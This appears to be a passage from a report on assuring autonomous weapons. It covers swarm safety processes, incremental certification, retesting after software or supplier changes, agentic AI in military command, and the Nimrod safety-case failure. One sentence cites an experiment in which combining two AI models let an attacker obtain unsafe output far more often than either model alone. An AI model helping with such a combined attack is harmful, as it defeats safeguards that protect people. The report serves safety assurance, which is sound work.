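The argument also has to show that nothing important is missing from the four sub-claims, and a long checklist can help. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 questions about risk, drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons and sorted into 13 groups. One group covers whether a person remains legally accountable throughout, and another covers whether the system records its actions for later analysis. The four sub-claims address neither of these, nor whether the fail-safe location is clear of boats. Including opponents' questions is sensible because a builder is unlikely to think of all of them, but the list still covers only risks that somebody has already thought of.

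### AERoS, a process for swarms

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out the process that supplied the requirements for the coat-fetching robots. It is a process for building an assurance case for a whole swarm, adapted from AMLAS, a University of York process for systems that use machine learning. AERoS has six stages, and the team can return to an earlier one whenever it finds a problem.

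| Stage | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the hazards, the surroundings and the robots | Safety requirements for the swarm as a whole |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable limits and checks them | Limits for normal operation, for faults and for the worst case |
| 3. Data | Decides what the robots can sense and share, and what tests must include | Data requirements, test environments and measures of success |
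| 4. Behaviour | Writes rules for individual robots and tests the swarm that results | A candidate algorithm and a log of design reasons |
| 5. Verification | Checks each requirement by a method that suits it | A log of results |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the algorithm on real robots and tests them in realistic scenarios | Test results and a log of expected differences between tests and use |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a standard argument with that stage's evidence. The six arguments together form the safety case. Stage 5 allows different methods. For example, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest physical tests or simulation for a robot with faulty wheels, whose movement is hard to model, and a probabilistic model for the share of robots that stand still.

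Their example is a cloakroom swarm for events with 50 to 10,000 guests. They wrote numerical limits for it, including that robots must stay below 0.5 metres per second within 2 m of a trained worker and below 0.25 within 3 m of a guest. They reviewed the limits with a safety engineer and checked all but one in a simulated copy of a 4 m by 4 m laboratory. The exception was a requirement that people carry devices telling the robots where they are, which civilians near a military target do not do. The speed limits depend on the robots knowing where people are, so the unchecked requirement may be among the most important.

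Some of the limits are precise but would be very hard to test. The swarm must have less than one high-speed collision per day of faultless operation, and collisions must rise by less than 0.1% when communications fail completely in a tenth of the robots. If the swarm normally had one collision every ten days, a 0.1% rise would mean one extra collision every 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

*AERoS* would help the builders of the glide weapons mainly by making them write separate requirements for faults. But its example requirements cover only complete communication failures. The two-second rule fails when a radio falls silent and then recovers, and the builders would have to think of that possibility themselves. *AERoS* shows how to organise a case but provides little evidence that the resulting cases are sound, because it leaves a worked example of the entire process to future work.

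### Approving one task at a time

In task-based certification, an authority approves a weapon for named tasks in stated conditions rather than for everything it might do, much as a pilot qualifies first for daytime flights and later for night flying or carrier landings. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends testing whether a system can perform whole tasks and withholding approval for any task that lacks enough evidence. The first stage of gradual fielding, which allows releases only over open water, would need such a certificate, naming the software version and the enabled plays.

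A licence that widens as evidence accumulates would also cover the later stages. The Institute for Defense Analyses examined such a licence for systems that adapt because, according to its summary, their response to the same input can change, which makes comprehensive testing beforehand impractical or impossible.

Licensing spreads the testing out but does not necessarily reduce it. Suppose an authority wants to rule out a failure rate above 5% in each of five conditions: open water, sea mist, GPS jamming, data-link jamming and coasts with ridges. Each condition requires 59 releases without a failure, or 295 in total, but a unit can start using the weapons over open water after the first 59. The 295 releases would not cover mist and jamming together, so the certificate should state whether it allows use in combined conditions.

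The comparison with people is limited because a machine must be tested for abilities that an examiner of people takes for granted. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating autonomous vehicles*, point out that a driving test can be short because the examiner can assume the learner has human abilities. An examiner who watches a learner drive at noon need not check that the learner can recognise a child at dusk. But a seeker that recognises a missile launcher at noon may well fail to do so at dusk.

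Someone also has to issue the licence, and in the United States several bodies already approve parts of a weapon. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, explains that any munition the services could use in joint operations needs a joint safety review of its storage, handling, transport and use. This is separate from the senior review that some autonomous weapons need. According to IDA, such safety bodies act as certifiers, but their work is poorly integrated with development and other testing. A shared assurance case could help by showing each body which of its conclusions relied on another's evidence.

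### When the software or the group changes

Suppose the builders release version 8, in which a weapon counts another as lost after five seconds instead of two, and hope to extend the licence to cover use against an enemy who can jam the data link. Repeating every test would be safest but could take months, and repeating only the failed test would be reckless. The builders can use the assurance case to decide which tests to repeat if it lists what each piece of evidence depends on. When one of those dependencies changes, the evidence no longer counts until an engineer has shown that the change does not affect it.

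| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The limit for silence becomes five seconds | Seeker tests; proof of the aim-point check | All tests of failed links and cancelled weapons |
| The builders retrain the seeker | Proof of the aim-point check; model of the target-sharing rule | All seeker tests; timing tests on the weapon's processor |
| The enemy gets a stronger GPS jammer | Proof of the aim-point check, as a piece of logic | Measurements of position error |
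| Another company's weapon takes B's place | Seeker and area tests of A, C and D | All tests of the newcomer, and all tests of the group |

The third row changes no code, so a programme that retests only after software releases would miss it.

The Department of Defense guidebook suggests code isolation, which separates critical software from the rest so that a minor change needs only limited tests. It costs more at the start and needs a modular design. For the glide weapons, the separation would also have to cover timing. Without any change to the area monitor's code, a larger seeker network on a shared processor might delay the monitor by half a second, during which B flies 125 m.

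Testers comparing two versions need enough missions to tell a real change from chance. If the number of targets destroyed per mission has a standard deviation of 0.6, and testers fly each version through 50 simulated missions, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.12. A decline from 3.6 targets to 3.5 would be smaller than that error, so testers could not distinguish it from chance. They would need about 290 missions per version for that decline to equal two standard errors.

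Richard and colleagues address a harder case, in which behaviour changes without an update. They studied agentic AI in military command and control. Such AI pursues a goal through many steps, using tools, memory and often other AI agents. They identified eight assumptions from 240 documented test practices, including that a system's connections are fixed and that an old result still applies unless someone formally changes the system. They argue that agentic AI weakens all eight, so a programme can complete every required test without showing how the system will behave in service.

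The paper concludes that current methods cannot support a broad claim about such a system, but that ten narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. These include claims that the system is trustworthy in a limited role, that testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from random variation, and that they can trace a group's failure to its source. The paper excludes simple rule-based systems, so not all of this applies to the four weapons. The weapons' messages have a fixed format, whereas AI agents may send one another free text, and a glide weapon carries no memory from one mission to the next. An uncrewed aircraft that learned from each flight would be much more like the systems in the paper.

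The advice on changes in membership carries over best. Richard and colleagues quote a rule from Reid and colleagues that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The authority therefore has to reconsider the whole group when a member joins, as well as approve the new member. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two AI models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone.

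A new vendor's weapon could cause similar trouble in a simpler way. Suppose it takes B's place and saves battery power by broadcasting only when it has something new to report. It might pass every test on its own. In the group, D would take its silence to mean it was lost, and would leave the command post to attack the northern launcher, which the new weapon was already attacking. If either of two companies can supply each of the four weapons, there are 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, possible combinations, and a third company raises the number to 81. The authority could approve a few named combinations and forbid the rest. Using several suppliers can reduce common-cause failures, a risk that Richard and colleagues also see in systems built on the same AI model, but the force must test more combinations to gain that protection.

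They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and feeding it a sample of the inputs that the fielded one receives. Engineers could do this with the weapons' recorded broadcasts, running versions 7 and 8 on the same messages and examining the first point where their choices differ. After that point they would need a simulator, because the other weapons would have reacted to the new choice and the recording would be of little use.

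Richard and colleagues propose giving evidence an expiry condition and an owner. The measurement of position error, for example, might expire after a year, or as soon as intelligence staff report a new jammer, and a named engineer would have to renew it. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods they discuss come from preprints and that nobody has validated them in command and control. Their expiry proposal is easy to adopt because it needs no new technology, but someone has to be willing to suspend a weapon when its evidence expires.

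### The Nimrod's safety case

The people who write an assurance case usually want approval. They choose the claims, select the evidence and decide when the argument is good enough, so they can easily produce a document that confirms what they already believe.

The standard military example is the British Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft also used for surveillance. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case concerned with safety), with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, published in October 2009 and excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

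The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave found that it was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the task became a box-ticking exercise, and that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings.

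Long service was weak evidence on this point, because even 30 years without a fatal fire of this kind would rule out only a rate above about one every ten years across the fleet. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* records the review's finding that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and a modification for air-to-air refuelling, and that the loss would then have been avoided. The review therefore blamed the way people had used safety cases. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes a similar view from Lord Cullen, who led a British rail accident inquiry, that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

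Defenders of assurance cases usually recommend independent challenge. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so calling a reviewer independent is not enough. Reviewers need time, access to the design, the right to order tests, and a direct line to the authority that decides. With these, a fresh examination can find many problems that earlier reviews missed. The Department of Defense guidebook summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests, a team asked what would happen if each command was missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Applied to the glide weapons, the question "What if D takes over B's target while B is still working?" exposes the fault in the two-second rule.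 The guidebook cautions that results depend heavily on the analysts' skill.

Two teams that review a case separately can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so they have missed about five. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

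Another safeguard is to record doubts inside the case. Engineers call these doubts defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound. One defeater for version 8 might be that the enemy may jam the data link for six seconds. The builders have to answer it with evidence, change the design, or restrict the licence, and the authority signs for any doubt that remains open. Recording doubts can become a formality too. If a case lists 40 doubts and none has changed the design, the tests or the operating envelope, the authority should suspect that its writers chose doubts they could already answer.

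As in a strict flight test, authors should also state in advance what would make them withdraw a claim. For the seeker, they could have an outside team place 60 lorries under camouflage nets. They would agree to withdraw the second sub-claim if the seeker accepted even one as a launcher. A seeker that wrongly accepts 5% of such lorries would have about a 95% chance of failing this test. Another hundred pictures of launchers on dry ground at noon would add to the file without testing the claim.
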